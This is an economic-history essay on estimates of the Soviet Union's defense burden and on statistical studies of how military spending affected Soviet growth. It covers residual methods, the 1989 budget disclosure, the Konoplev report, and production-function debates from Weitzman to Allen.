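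William T. Lee, the former CIA analyst, took a different route. The Soviet government published the total output of its machinery industry, which made tanks and missiles as well as tractors and lathes. Lee subtracted everything that he could trace to a civilian use, including machines for factories, parts for other industries and additions to stocks. He treated what was left over, the machinery residual, as weapons procurement, and then added the other costs of the forces:

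weapons procurement = machinery output − known civilian uses

The subtraction magnifies errors. Suppose the machinery industry makes 200 billion rubles' worth of goods and 160 billion goes to civilians. An analyst who is wrong by 3 percent on each total can miss the true residual of 40 billion by as much as 10.8 billion, or 27 percent.

| Case | Machinery output | Civilian uses | Residual | Error in residual |
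|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 200 | 160 | 40 | – |
| Output 3% too high, civilian uses 3% too low | 206 | 155.2 | 50.8 | +27% |
| Output 3% too low, civilian uses 3% too high | 194 | 164.8 | 29.2 | −27% |

The error in the defense burden is smaller, because procurement is only part of military spending. If pay, upkeep and research come to another 50 billion rubles and GNP is 600 billion, the true burden is 15 percent, and the two mistaken estimates are 16.8 and 13.2 percent. Errors of that size can still make a slight rise over a decade look like a steep one, or like a fall.

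Harrison cites a 1937 archival document which shows that Soviet officials understood the danger of publishing figures that would let a foreigner calculate a residual for heavy industry and so discover the volume of arms purchases. This suggests that the residual did contain arms purchases, and that officials had a reason to tamper with the figures used to calculate it.

Estimates of growth also depended on how analysts adjusted for inflation. The official index showed machinery prices falling by about a fifth during the 1970s. CIA analysts thought that military machinery prices had risen by 4 percent a year, or nearly half over the decade, because factories passed off price increases as improvements in quality. Using the official index to convert a decade of weapons purchases into constant prices therefore produces much higher growth than allowing for this hidden inflation. An early version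 of Lee's estimate for 1980 was 108 to 126 billion rubles in 1970 prices, well above the later version in current prices.

Two other attempts rested on guesses about how Soviet statisticians had hidden weapons production. The economist Dmitri Steinberg suspected that the official national accounts excluded most defense production. He rebuilt the accounts so that the hidden flows of goods and money balanced, and arrived at 81.2 billion rubles for 1980. Peter Wiles, a British economist, suspected that the accounts included new weapons only after subtracting the value lost as old ones wore out or were scrapped. If the forces bought 30 billion rubles' worth of new weapons while old ones lost 25 billion in value, the accounts would show only 5 billion. Harrison considers Wiles's idea the cleverest of all, but nobody has confirmed either guess.

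### Whether Soviet GNP was smaller than the CIA thought

These economists were all arguing about military spending, the numerator of the defense burden. Igor Birman, an economist who had emigrated from the Soviet Union, and the Swedish economist Anders Åslund argued that the denominator, GNP, was also wrong. They thought the CIA greatly overestimated Soviet GNP because it overvalued shoddy or unwanted goods and counted output that existed only in managers' reports. If GNP was smaller, the same military spending was a larger share of it.

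The argument is strongest when military spending and GNP are both in dollars. The United States spent about 6 percent of its output on defense in 1980. If Soviet forces cost as much as American ones, the Soviet burden was about 12 percent if the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, and about 18 percent if it was a third of the size. But these shares are calculated at American prices, so they do not measure what the Soviet economy gave up.

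In rubles, the argument works only if the GNP total was too high. If the CIA's spending figure of 94 billion rubles for 1980 were 20 percent of GNP, GNP would be 470 billion rubles instead of the official 619 billion, so about a quarter of the official total would have to be fictitious or worthless. For a share of 25 percent, about two fifths would have to be.

Harrison describes 88 cases between 1943 and 1962 in which party investigators caught managers faking plan fulfilment. In the 22 cases where the size of the fraud was recorded, it averaged about 14 percent of a year's plan. These were serious offenders, so the average for all factories was presumably much lower, and false reports alone are unlikely to have inflated GNP by a quarter. Worthless goods could have inflated it further, though it is hard to say by how much. Birman and Åslund's case is a good reason to raise a ruble estimate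 of 15 percent by a point or two, but not to 25 percent.

A dispute inside the US government shows how easily the choice of GNP figure can distort estimates of the defense burden. In February 1982, a professor whose name is redacted wrote to Andrew Marshall at the Pentagon to warn that the CIA's own data put the Soviet burden for 1980 near 20 percent. The letter, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Ruble Estimates of Defense Burden* (1982), drew on a CIA conference about Soviet military prices held two months earlier. It compared the same spending with two GNP estimates, one based on the official Soviet growth rate of 5.1 percent a year during the 1970s and the other on the CIA's estimate of 3.5 percent, which made GNP about 15 percent smaller by 1980.

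| How the letter measured spending | Burden with official growth | Burden with CIA growth |
|---|---|---|
| Building-block method, 1970 prices | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| Building-block method, adjusted for hidden inflation | 15.8% | 18.8% |
| Machinery residual, 1970 prices | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Machinery residual, 1980 prices | 17.0% | 20.3% |

The professor believed the higher residual figures revealed weapons that the CIA had failed to count. Marshall forwarded the letter to Harry Rowen, chairman of the National Intelligence Council, and warned that an unexplained jump from 15 to 20 percent would discredit the estimates. Maurice Ernst, the council's officer for economics, replied that the writer had misunderstood hidden inflation and misused the calculation.

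Ernst seems to have been right about the rows in 1980 prices. Suppose a factory's sales rise from 100 rubles to 160 over ten years, and Soviet statisticians count all of the increase as real growth while the CIA counts half of it as inflation. They would disagree about how much the factory's output had grown, but its sales would be 160 rubles either way. A lower estimate of real growth therefore reduces GNP in 1970 prices but not in 1980 prices. Without the mistaken adjustment, the letter's two estimates in 1980 prices are about 16 and 17 percent, close to what the CIA and Lee found for that year.

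### The figure that Gorbachev disclosed in 1989

By 1986 the false budget was embarrassing Mikhail Gorbachev, who was trying to convince Western governments that the Soviet Union was not a threat. That November the party's central committee decided in principle to be more open about military matters. The Hoover Institution used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a defense-industry manager and arms negotiator, to reconstruct what happened next.

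In April 1987 Oleg Beliakov, the party secretary for the defense industry, proposed making up a figure for military spending. He wanted it to include the 20 billion rubles already published and, as a share of output, to be "not worse" than in the advanced capitalist countries, by which he probably meant no lower. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, opposed disclosure altogether. He thought that the true figure would be too small for anyone to believe and that explaining it would mean revealing much more about Soviet prices. He also worried that foreign customers would learn how cheaply the Soviet Union made the weapons it sold them. He saw some use in the myth of a vast military budget, because it helped excuse the low standard of living.

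The leadership put off the decision for two to three years, promising to publish after a price reform that never took place. On 30 May 1989 Gorbachev announced a defense budget of 77.3 billion rubles. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion* called the sum close to many Western estimates, but the newspaper's conversion valued the ruble at more than a dollar and a half. In rubles, the announced budget was far below the 110 to 125 billion given in that spring's joint CIA–DIA report, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*.

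The disclosed budget was 8.4 percent of GNP according to the Kataev papers, and 8.6 percent according to Masliukov and Glubokov. Masliukov and Glubokov add that this budget left out up to 15 billion rubles of costs, including investment in arms factories, some military research institutes and colleges, and stockpiles for wartime mobilization. With those items, the share was about 10 percent.

The new figure met both of Beliakov's conditions. It contained the old 20.2 billion rubles as a separate item, and at 8.4 percent of output it was above the American 5.9 percent. This match is a reason for suspicion, though an honest figure might also have met both conditions. Harrison, in *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths*, judges the figure probably better than a half-truth. CIA analysts thought the real total for 1989 could be as high as 130 to 160 billion rubles, or 14 to 17 percent of official GNP.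 Steinberg went to Moscow in 1990 and 1991 to ask statisticians and former arms-factory managers about hidden costs, and could not raise the total above 133 billion rubles.

### The heavy ruble

Subsidized prices account for much of the difference. Arms factories sold weapons to the Soviet military for less than they cost to make, and the state covered the losses from other parts of its budget. Economists called the military's ruble a "heavy ruble" because it bought more than a civilian ruble did.

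Harrison works out how heavy the ruble was from subsidies that Steinberg had identified for 1988. The forces paid 34.2 billion rubles for weapons that year. The state gave arms factories 20.4 billion in direct subsidies, the same factories shifted another 3.8 billion of costs onto their civilian products, and subsidies from their suppliers came to 20.5 billion:

34.2 + 20.4 + 3.8 + 20.5 = 78.9 billion rubles

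78.9 ÷ 34.2 ≈ 2.3

One heavy ruble therefore bought as much weaponry as 2.3 unsubsidized ones. The economist Christopher Davis estimated that it bought three to four times as much machinery and equipment as an unsubsidized ruble.

Adding the 44.7 billion rubles of subsidies to the disclosed budget of 77.3 billion gives 122 billion, which is much closer to the Western estimates. The low arms prices had also reduced GNP, so GNP rises by the same 44.7 billion and the burden becomes 12.6 percent. Including Masliukov and Glubokov's omitted items raises it to about 14 percent. The sum combines subsidies from 1988 with a budget for 1989. It also uses Steinberg's subsidies, so its closeness to Steinberg's limit of 133 billion is not independent confirmation.

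Akhromeev believed that the Soviet Union got its forces cheaply. The Hoover Institution account takes this as evidence that Soviet leaders did not feel crushed by military spending, which is probably true. But Akhromeev saw prices in heavy rubles, so weapons would have seemed cheap to him whatever they cost the rest of the economy.

### Claims of 20 percent or more

Several figures above 20 percent come from the late 1980s, and most depend on a wide definition of defense. Steinberg's final estimate was 20 to 21 percent of GNP for 1987 and 1988, including hidden costs such as foreign aid and preparations for wartime mobilization. The estimate of 133 billion rubles for 1989, however, was about 14 percent of official GNP. The burden cannot have fallen that far in a year, so the two estimates must differ in what they cover or in the GNP figure they use.

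The Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that campaigned for a stronger defense, published an estimate of 23 to 25 percent in May 1989. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the committee reached this figure by adding pensions, parts of the space program, the system for directing a war and most military research, which it said other estimates left out. The CIA's estimates did include military research, so the committee exaggerated the difference on at least that point.

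Gorbachev's figure is the most quoted and the least clear. In the English edition of his memoirs, which Harrison cites, Gorbachev recalls finding on taking office that military spending was 20 percent of GNP rather than 6 percent. In the Russian text, *Жизнь и реформы* (*Life and Reforms*), he writes that military spending was 40 percent of the state budget rather than 16, and that the output of the military-industrial complex was 20 percent of the gross social product rather than 6. Gross social product, a Soviet measure of total output, was much larger than GNP because it counted steel once as steel and again as part of a tank, so a share of it cannot be used as a measure of the defense burden.

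Gorbachev's claim that defense took 40 percent of the state budget is easier to test. The budget was 294.6 billion rubles in 1980, and 40 percent of that would be 118 billion, or 19 percent of GNP. He may therefore have had a burden of about a fifth of GNP in mind. But the 16 percent he dismisses is almost exactly the defense share of the budget that his government disclosed in 1989, and he writes as if that disclosure had revealed the 40 percent. Harrison finds nothing in the Gorbachev-era disclosures to support a figure of 20 percent of GNP.

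### The Konoplev report

The largest figures come from a photocopy of a secret report on defense spending from 1976 to 1980, which someone sent unsolicited to Peter Wiles in 1991 or 1992. The thirteen-page typewritten report is dated 7 January 1981 and signed by B. V. Konoplev, the party chief of Perm, an arms-making region. Wiles showed it to a few colleagues but decided not to circulate it more widely until someone confirmed it or ten years had passed. He died in 1997, and Harrison published the contents in 2003.

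The report puts military spending at 133.7 billion rubles in 1976 and 165.6 billion in 1980. The 1980 figure is 75 percent above the CIA's estimate for that year and more than three times the 48.9 billion that Masliukov and Glubokov give. To compare the 1980 figure with other countries' spending, Harrison removes construction, pensions and the rent of foreign bases, which leaves 138.1 billion rubles, or 22.3 percent of GNP at established prices. If the report used unsubsidized prices, the right comparison is with GNP at factor cost, which gives a share of 24.6 percent.

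The numbers are too neat to come from real accounts. Spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion rubles in each of three successive years. Maintenance of the forces takes 40 percent of the five-year total, weapons 25 percent, and research and construction 10 percent each. Within maintenance, the strategic missile forces get 35 percent and the ground forces 25 percent, and most of the smaller subdivisions are also whole percentages. Wiles thought the percentages might be rules of thumb that the defense ministry used to divide its money. Harrison thinks it more likely that the ministry refused to give Konoplev's staff exact figures, so they had to work backward from a total and some rough shares.

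Some of the details are hard to believe on any explanation. The missile forces have a larger payroll than the ground forces, which had several times as many soldiers. Troops in Afghanistan cost 16.5 billion rubles over the five years, against 11 billion for those in East Germany, the largest Soviet garrison abroad. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan only in December 1979, so nearly all of the 16.5 billion would have to have been spent in 1980, when it would have been a tenth of the military budget.

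Heavy rubles cannot explain the size of the total. If Konoplev used unsubsidized prices, his figures should exceed the disclosed 1989 budget mainly on weapons. Harrison finds that weapons spending is almost the same in both, at 37.0 billion rubles a year in the report and 35.2 billion in the 1989 budget. Most of the 70 billion ruble gap is in maintenance, construction and foreign commitments. Julian Cooper, a specialist on the Soviet arms industry, suggested that someone had repriced the budget in proportion to American prices, which would make soldiers expensive and machinery cheap. That would fit the pattern, but there is nothing about prices in the report, and it would have been odd to prepare such a calculation for a party congress.

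The report's origins are also unclear. Konoplev signed it as head of a "Military-Industrial Commission" that no other source mentions. The commission's name is nearly the same as that of a powerful government body that someone else ran. Harrison scored the document out of ten on each of four tests of authenticity, and remarks that its total of 21 out of 40 is about what one would get by tossing a coin. It scored 7 for originality, because it is a copy but carries stamps and file numbers, 6 for completeness, 8 for resemblance to other official papers, and 0 for agreement with other evidence.

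Later work has not supported the Konoplev figure. Harrison leaves it out of a 2017 table of estimates for 1980, and the paper's main finding, that Soviet leaders themselves could not discover what they were spending, also counts against it. If they could not, a regional party official probably could not have given them a figure accurate to two decimal places.

### Rival estimates for 1980

Harrison lists the main estimates for 1980 in current rubles. The Konoplev figure, after his adjustments, appears here for comparison.

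| Estimate | Billion rubles | Share of GNP | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konoplev report, adjusted | 138.1 | 22.3% | Document of uncertain origin |
| DIA, high | 107 | 17.3% | Official budget plus hidden items |
| Lee, high | 106 | 17.1% | Machinery residual |
| DIA, low | 96 | 15.5% | Official budget plus hidden items |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% | Building-block method |
| Lee, low | 93 | 15.0% | Machinery residual |
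| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% | Reconstructed national accounts |
| Soviet budget, by the 1989 definition | 48.9 | 7.9% | Later official disclosure |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% | Official budget plus hidden items |
| Soviet budget, as published | 17.1 | 2.8% | Official defense line |

The estimates between 13 and 17 percent deserve the most weight because they come from methods that have little in common, although the CIA and Lee both knew the leaked total for 1970.

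The two estimates of 7.9 percent match, but the later Soviet figure is in heavy rubles. If weapons made up the same share of the budget in 1980 as in 1989, and one heavy ruble was worth 2.3 ordinary ones, the 48.9 billion becomes about 78 billion, or 12 percent of a GNP increased by the same amount. That is close to Steinberg's estimate, and it still excludes the items that Masliukov and Glubokov say the budget omitted.

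Very different evidence supports the two ends of the range often given for the Soviet defense burden, 15 to 25 percent of output for decades. The lower end rests on the CIA's long series of estimates in 1982 prices, with Lee's figures on either side. That series stays close to 15 percent from 1960 onward and exceeds 20 percent only in the early 1950s.

For later years, every estimate of 20 percent or more covers a few years at most. Steinberg and the Committee on the Present Danger used broad definitions, Gorbachev gave no source, and the Konoplev report may not be genuine. There is therefore good evidence that the Soviet Union sustained a burden of about 15 percent for thirty years, but only weak evidence that it sustained 20 to 25 percent for anywhere near that long.

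## Statistical studies of defense spending and Soviet growth

Economists who tried to estimate how much growth the Soviet Union lost by spending about 15 percent of GNP on defense found that the answer depended largely on how productive Soviet investment was, and they disagreed about that. Moving a ruble from investment to defense reduces future output only if the investment would have been productive.

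In the second of Harrison's two textbook cases, the military's extra resources come out of investment, and growth slows only for a time. Suppose a state raises defense from 10 to 15 percent of output by cutting investment from 30 to 25 percent. In the standard growth model, the capital stock settles in the long run at a fixed multiple of output:

capital ÷ output = investment share ÷ (growth rate + depreciation rate)

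Cutting the investment share by a sixth therefore lowers this multiple by a sixth. If capital's share is one third, meaning that 1 percent more capital adds a third of a percent to output, long-run output varies with the square root of the multiple:

new output ÷ old output = √(25 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.91

Output eventually ends up about 9 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and then grows at the old rate. With growth of 5 percent a year and depreciation of 3 percent, the cut initially lowers growth by about 0.4 percentage points, and the economy is halfway to its new path after about 13 years.

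Taking the extra 5 points of output from investment eventually lowers household consumption about as much as taking them directly from consumption. If households consume 60 percent of output, the direct cut lowers consumption by 8 percent at once, while the cut to investment lowers it by 9 percent over several decades. Leaders who worry mainly about the next few years therefore have a reason to cut investment first.

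The CIA's director, Richard Helms, thought Soviet leaders were doing this. According to Noren, Helms told Congress in January 1968 that they were favoring defense, and to a lesser extent consumption, over investment, and that growth was bound to suffer. Growth did slow, but not for lack of investment. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, gives these annual growth rates, taken from Ofer:

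| Period | GNP | Labor | Capital | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 5.7% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 1960–70 | 5.2% | 1.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| 1970–75 | 3.7% | 1.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| 1975–80 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 6.8% | −0.4% |
| 1980–85 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 6.3% | −0.5% |

Soviet capital grew faster than output in every period, and three times as fast by the early 1980s. The ratio of capital to output rose for 35 years, when it should have fallen if the military had been depriving the economy of investment. Either extra capital had become less useful, or the economy was using all its resources less efficiently.

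### Weitzman's production function

In 1970 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that extra capital had become less useful. Most earlier studies had used a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which 1 percent more capital always adds the same percentage to output, however much capital there already is. The productivity column in the table above also depends on that assumption. Weitzman fitted a more general function to Soviet data:

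Y = A[ηK^(−ρ) + (1 − η)L^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, A is the level of technology and η is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labor, is 1 ÷ (1 + ρ). Weitzman estimated η at 0.639 and ρ at 1.481, which implies an elasticity of about 0.4. When capital per worker rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra machine relative to an extra worker falls by about 2.5 percent under these estimates, compared with 1 percent under a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1.

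The difference grows as an economy accumulates capital. The table shows how much 1 percent more capital adds to output, starting from a year in which capital and labor are both set to 1.

| Capital per worker | Weitzman's function | Cobb-Douglas, capital share one third |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.64% | 0.33% |
| 2 times | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| 4 times | 0.19% | 0.33% |
| 8 times | 0.08% | 0.33% |

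At the growth rates Allen gives, Soviet capital per worker rose about fourfold between 1950 and 1970 and about ninefold by 1985. If 1950 is the starting year, new capital was adding very little by the 1980s, and productivity need not have declined.

This could happen if factories had more machines than workers to run them. Allen cites figures collected by the economist Boris Rumer, in which the share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 4.9 percent in 1970 and 12.2 percent in 1985. In the 1970s a research director at Gosplan, the state planning agency, reported that 10 to 12 percent of newly added capital stood unused for lack of workers.

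Noren reports that CIA analysts reached a similar result in 1970. They fitted a function of this type and found "strongly diminishing" returns to new investment, so raising the investment rate might not even prevent growth from slowing. Neither the CIA nor academic economists could settle which function was right, and the CIA went back to Cobb-Douglas because it was simpler and more familiar.

A low elasticity has two seemingly conflicting implications for the cost of defense. Harrison points out that if capital replaces labor poorly, a country can maintain its growth only by repeatedly raising the investment share, so even a constant defense share becomes a greater obstacle to growth each year. But a low elasticity also means that the investment given up for defense was worth little, because the country already had more capital than it could use.

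Both can be true. If the capital stock is 3.75 times output and the state moves 5 percent of output from the military to investment, capital grows 1.3 percentage points faster. Under Weitzman's production function, this adds about 0.9 points to output growth at the starting level of capital per worker, but only 0.1 points once capital per worker has risen eightfold. Because extra capital added so little output by the 1980s, Soviet leaders would have needed much more investment to restore growth, and the amount they could have taken from the military would have helped little.

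If Weitzman was right, the late Soviet economy lost more from the military's use of labor than from its use of machinery. If 1 percent more capital adds only 0.08 percent to output, 1 percent more labor adds 0.92 percent. Greenslade roughly estimated that the military used 9 percent of labor. Moving half of those people into civilian work would have raised civilian output by about 4 percent, a one-time gain.

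### Easterly and Fischer's regressions

Easterly and Fischer (1995) tested the effect of defense more directly in *The Soviet Economic Decline* by comparing the Soviet Union with other countries. They started from a standard regression that predicts a country's growth from its investment and accumulation of human capital, such as schooling. Between 1960 and 1989, Soviet growth fell further short of its predicted rate than any other country's, and the shortfall widened over time.

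Easterly and Fischer then asked whether military spending could account for the shortfall, using an equation from earlier work by the economist Daniel Landau. Harrison reports that they confirmed Landau's inverted U. At low levels of defense spending, countries that spent more grew faster, while at high levels those that spent more grew more slowly. Soviet spending was far into the range where higher spending went with slower growth. Easterly and Fischer found some evidence that defense had "modestly contributed" to the decline, and in an earlier version they called the evidence tentative. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth*, describes the military result as not very significant. According to Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, they did not consider military overspending a plausible explanation for such an extreme case.

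A regression of this kind could hardly have produced a more certain result. Few countries spend close to 15 percent of output on defense in peacetime, so the height of the curve at that level depends on a handful of unusual cases. The Soviet Union also had central planning, closed markets and state ownership, unlike most of the sample, and the regression has no good way to separate the effect of military spending from the effects of these and other differences.

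Like Weitzman, Easterly and Fischer attributed most of the slowdown in Soviet growth to the difficulty of replacing labor with capital. Using CIA data for 1950 to 1987, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.37, with productivity growing about 1.1 percent a year in every decade. The Soviet Union had relied no more on accumulating capital than Japan or South Korea had, but its capital was a poorer substitute for labor.

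Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple error in this estimate. Easterly and Fischer let the rate of technical progress differ between decades, but they multiplied each decade's rate by the total number of years since the data began. Suppose technology improves by 2 percent a year in the 1950s and 1 percent a year in the 1960s. It should be about 20 percent above its starting level after ten years and about 21 percent above it after eleven. In their equation, it would fall to 11 percent above that level in the eleventh year, because the new 1 percent rate applied to all eleven years. Soviet output had no such sudden drops, so the equation fitted best with a nearly constant rate of progress, and a low elasticity had to account for the slowdown.

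Saul sets the original and corrected estimates side by side:

| | Easterly and Fischer | Beare's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Productivity growth, 1950s | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Productivity growth, 1960s | 1.1% | 1.35% |
| Productivity growth, 1970s | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Productivity growth, 1980–87 | 1.1% | −0.1% |

In their *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism but said that a modified model still gave a low elasticity. According to Saul, the modified model let the rate of progress change smoothly over time. It also showed productivity growth falling steeply, contrary to the original study.

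Simon reports that Beare thought the standard errors and the disagreements between data sets were so large that almost nothing could be said about the elasticity, and Beare did not claim that 0.75 was the right number. Saul's own replications support Beare's view. The elasticity was between 0.37 and 0.40 with CIA data, but 0.69 with output and labor figures from the Conference Board, an American research organization.

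Studies using other methods also disagree. *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth* (1990) let the elasticity vary over time and found it below 1 for the whole economy and falling quickly. Bairam (1991), in *Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Progress and Returns to Scale*, found that Cobb-Douglas, which has an elasticity of 1, fitted four of the five major branches of industry studied, all except food processing.

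These differences greatly affect the estimated cost of defense. After capital per worker has risen eightfold, 1 percent more capital still adds about 0.36 percent to output under Beare's corrected estimates, compared with 0.08 percent under Weitzman's. The investment that the military displaced would therefore have added more than four times as much to output. But under Beare's estimates, the slowdown also came mainly from falling productivity rather than surplus capital. If defense did serious harm, most of it must therefore have come through lower productivity, and a production function does not show what lowered productivity.

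### Allen's case for misdirected investment

Allen tested Weitzman's explanation by simulating the Soviet economy from 1928 to 1989. For each year, he calculated output from Weitzman's function, added new capital using the actual Soviet investment rate, and subtracted 3 percent of the old capital. He left out most of the 1940s and made no separate allowance for military spending, which could affect the result only through the investment rate. Simulated output per head in 1989 was within 10 percent of the actual figure. Simulated growth was fast under Stalin and slowed when actual growth did, but a run with an elasticity of 1 produced no slowdown.

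Allen nevertheless concluded that the low elasticity was an illusion, mainly from a comparison with Japan. In 1950 Japan was poorer than the Soviet Union, with output of $1,873 per head against $2,834, and it invested less, 17 percent of output against 22 percent. Both countries then raised investment to well over a third of output, but by 1989 Japan produced $17,757 per head and the Soviet Union $7,078. Estimates for Japan and other market economies put the elasticity at 1 or more, and it is hard to see why the same kinds of machines would replace labor so much less well in the Soviet Union.

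The statistical method assumes that firms choose the cheapest combination of capital and labor for their output, which Soviet firms did not do. If ministries pour capital into projects that yield almost nothing, capital rises quickly in the data while output barely moves. A low elasticity would produce the same pattern. Allen's figures for single industries suggest that ministries did invest this way. Between 1965 and 1975, the capital stock in electricity generation grew 2.1 times and output 2.3 times. In coal, between 1975 and 1985, capital grew by 62 percent and employment by a quarter, but output rose by only 4 percent.

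Allen blames two decisions. One was to modernize old factories instead of building new ones. By the 1970s, about 80 percent of investment in iron and steel went into existing plants, although Gosplan's own studies showed that adding capacity there cost 55 percent more than on a new site. Modernization did not save labor either. Plants in the Russian republic that received such investment in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18 percent. The other decision was to develop Siberian coal, oil and ore almost regardless of cost as the deposits farther west ran down. Energy's share of industrial investment rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 39 percent in 1985, not counting pipelines.

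The military burden grew little compared with these sums. Allen uses a CIA estimate that defense rose from 12 percent of output in the late 1960s to 16 percent in the early 1980s. If all 4 points had gone into investment instead, the investment rate would have been 40 percent rather than 36 percent, and output would eventually have been about 5 percent higher by the Cobb-Douglas arithmetic. Even if the whole gain had come within fifteen years, it would have added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, which had slowed by more than 3 points since the 1960s.

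That may be too generous, since the same ministries would have spent the money. Spending more on Siberian coal would have done little for growth. Allen thinks the military did more damage by taking research staff away from civilian industry.

This explanation fits the industry figures better than Weitzman's does, and it accounts for Bairam's finding that individual branches of industry had a normal elasticity even though the economy as a whole seemed not to. However, the industries Allen calls disasters were mostly coal, oil and steel, and some of their losses came from worsening deposits that any owner would have faced. Bad decisions and a real shortage of labor may both have contributed. Under either explanation, the Soviet Union was not short of the capital that a smaller army could have freed.

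### Fast growth under a heavy burden

Soviet GNP grew by 5.7 percent a year in the 1950s, faster than in any later decade, and productivity grew too. The decade began with the heaviest defense burden in the CIA's series, so a large defense share was not enough to stop growth. Allen ranks the Soviet Union as arguably the world's second most successful economy from 1928 to 1970, after Japan, by growth in output per head.

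The 1950s are an imperfect test, however, because the burden fell by about 10 points of GNP over the decade, freeing people and materials for civilian use, and the country was still recovering from the war. *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985* (Harrison 1998) cites an estimate that the capital stock in 1950 was only about half what it would have been had the prewar trend continued. Capital that scarce earns unusually high returns. Harrison found that postwar recovery alone can explain both the fast productivity growth after the war and the slowdown through the 1960s, and that clear evidence of worsening appears only in the 1970s.

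Defense is harder to blame if the slowdown began late. In earlier work that Harrison summarizes, Soviet GNP per head grew at a steady 3.6 percent a year from 1928 to 1974, apart from the losses of the war, and then by half a percent a year or less. Even in current prices, the defense burden rose by only a few percentage points between 1970 and the early 1980s, which by the arithmetic above would have reduced growth by a few tenths of a percentage point. For defense to explain a slowdown of 3 percentage points, most of its harm would have had to come from something other than a lower quantity of investment, such as lost research, or from damage that built up for years before it affected growth.

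Harrison's two textbook cases also assume that an economy already uses all its resources, but the Soviet economy of the 1930s had millions of underemployed peasants. Allen calculates that investment rose from 8 percent of output in 1928 to over 20 percent in the mid-1930s, while consumption per head rose by about a quarter over the decade. Abram Bergson's older estimates, however, showed no rise in consumption. The state was also rearming in these years. By moving peasants into factories, it could produce more weapons and more machinery without cutting consumption by an equal amount. By about 1970 it had run out of idle labor, so whatever the military used had to be taken from other uses.

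### Model experiments at the CIA and RAND

During the Cold War, American analysts did not yet have the historical evidence, so they built models of the Soviet economy and varied the military budget. Noren describes several of these exercises. In 1966 the CIA studied a disarmament scenario for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in which Soviet military spending fell by 13 percent between 1965 and 1970. The effect on economic growth was small, though consumers gained more. Defense took about 14 percent of GNP, so a 13 percent cut would have freed less than 2 percent of GNP, and a large effect on growth would have been surprising.

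The agency's most elaborate model, SOVSIM, dates from 1979. It had a production function for each of fifteen sectors and used Soviet input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to keep one sector from growing faster than its suppliers allowed. The model projected that GNP would grow by 2.5 percent a year from 1981 to 1985 if Soviet policy stayed as it had been before 1977. The analysts then tried a range of policies and outside conditions, including different levels of oil production and of Western demand for Soviet exports, but none changed the projection much.

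A 1982 paper assumed that defense would keep growing by 4.5 percent a year, and projected that GNP would grow by less than 2 percent a year in the 1980s and that consumption per head would fall after 1985. By February 1984 the CIA had lowered its estimate of defense growth and become more optimistic about energy, yet the new projection was still only about 2 percent. The analysts changed several assumptions at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of defense, but slower military growth clearly did not change the outlook much.

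Defense spending did change how much was left for households. In a hypothetical economy with a GNP of 100, 15 goes to defense, 30 to investment and 55 to consumption. GNP grows by 2 percent a year regardless of defense spending, and investment keeps its share.

| Annual growth of defense | Defense share after ten years | Annual growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 15.0% | 2.0% |
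| 0% | 12.3% | 2.5% |

Freezing the Soviet military budget instead of expanding it by 4.5 percent a year doubles the growth of consumption. After a decade, households are 13 percent better off than they would have been if the budget had kept growing.

Hopkins, Kennedy and Lawrence (1982) of RAND studied this choice in more detail in *The Tradeoff Between Consumption and Military Expenditures for the Soviet Union*. They used optimal control theory, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions over many years when each one limits the next. The method suits the problem because a planner who cuts investment to protect consumers this year has less output to divide later. They checked their model against past Soviet choices. They also ran it with slower productivity growth, continued bad weather and costlier energy, and with the higher rate of military growth that Rosefielde and Lee believed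 was correct.

In *Guns, Butter and Tools*, Becker (1982) reviewed three papers on these trade-offs and concluded that slowing the growth of military spending was no panacea for the Soviet economy in the short run. Becker still thought the military budget was a real burden that the leadership might not be able to ignore forever.

The models used Cobb-Douglas functions with a small weight on capital, so moving a few percent of output into investment could never add much to growth. The finding that policy made little difference was partly a result of that assumption. The models also could not easily represent how a smaller military might have improved civilian management or technology. Still, Noren judges the CIA's projections remarkably accurate against its own later estimates of growth. The 1984 paper concluded that without fundamental reform or great good luck, Soviet leaders could probably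 do little to change the trend before 1990.

### Whether the arms race broke the economy

According to a popular account of the Soviet collapse, the United States raised its military spending, the Soviet Union had to follow, and its weaker economy broke under the strain. Harrison sets out this argument using a model of the type proposed by the economist Murray Wolfson. The Soviet economy has to meet three minimum requirements out of its output Y:

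M(U) + C + I ≤ Y

M(U) is the military spending needed to deter an attack, and it rises with American military spending, U. C is the consumption needed to keep people loyal and working, and I is the investment needed to replace worn-out capital. If American military spending grows faster than the Soviet economy, M(U) takes a rising share of Soviet output, Y, until Y can no longer cover all three requirements. The leadership must then let the capital stock shrink, lose the population's loyalty or give up deterrence.

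Strain builds slowly in such a model. Suppose deterrence takes 15 percent of output and the economy can spare another 5 percent. If the military requirement grows by 3 percent a year and output by 2 percent, the reserve lasts about 30 years. If the requirement instead grows by 4.5 percent a year, the reserve lasts about 12 years.

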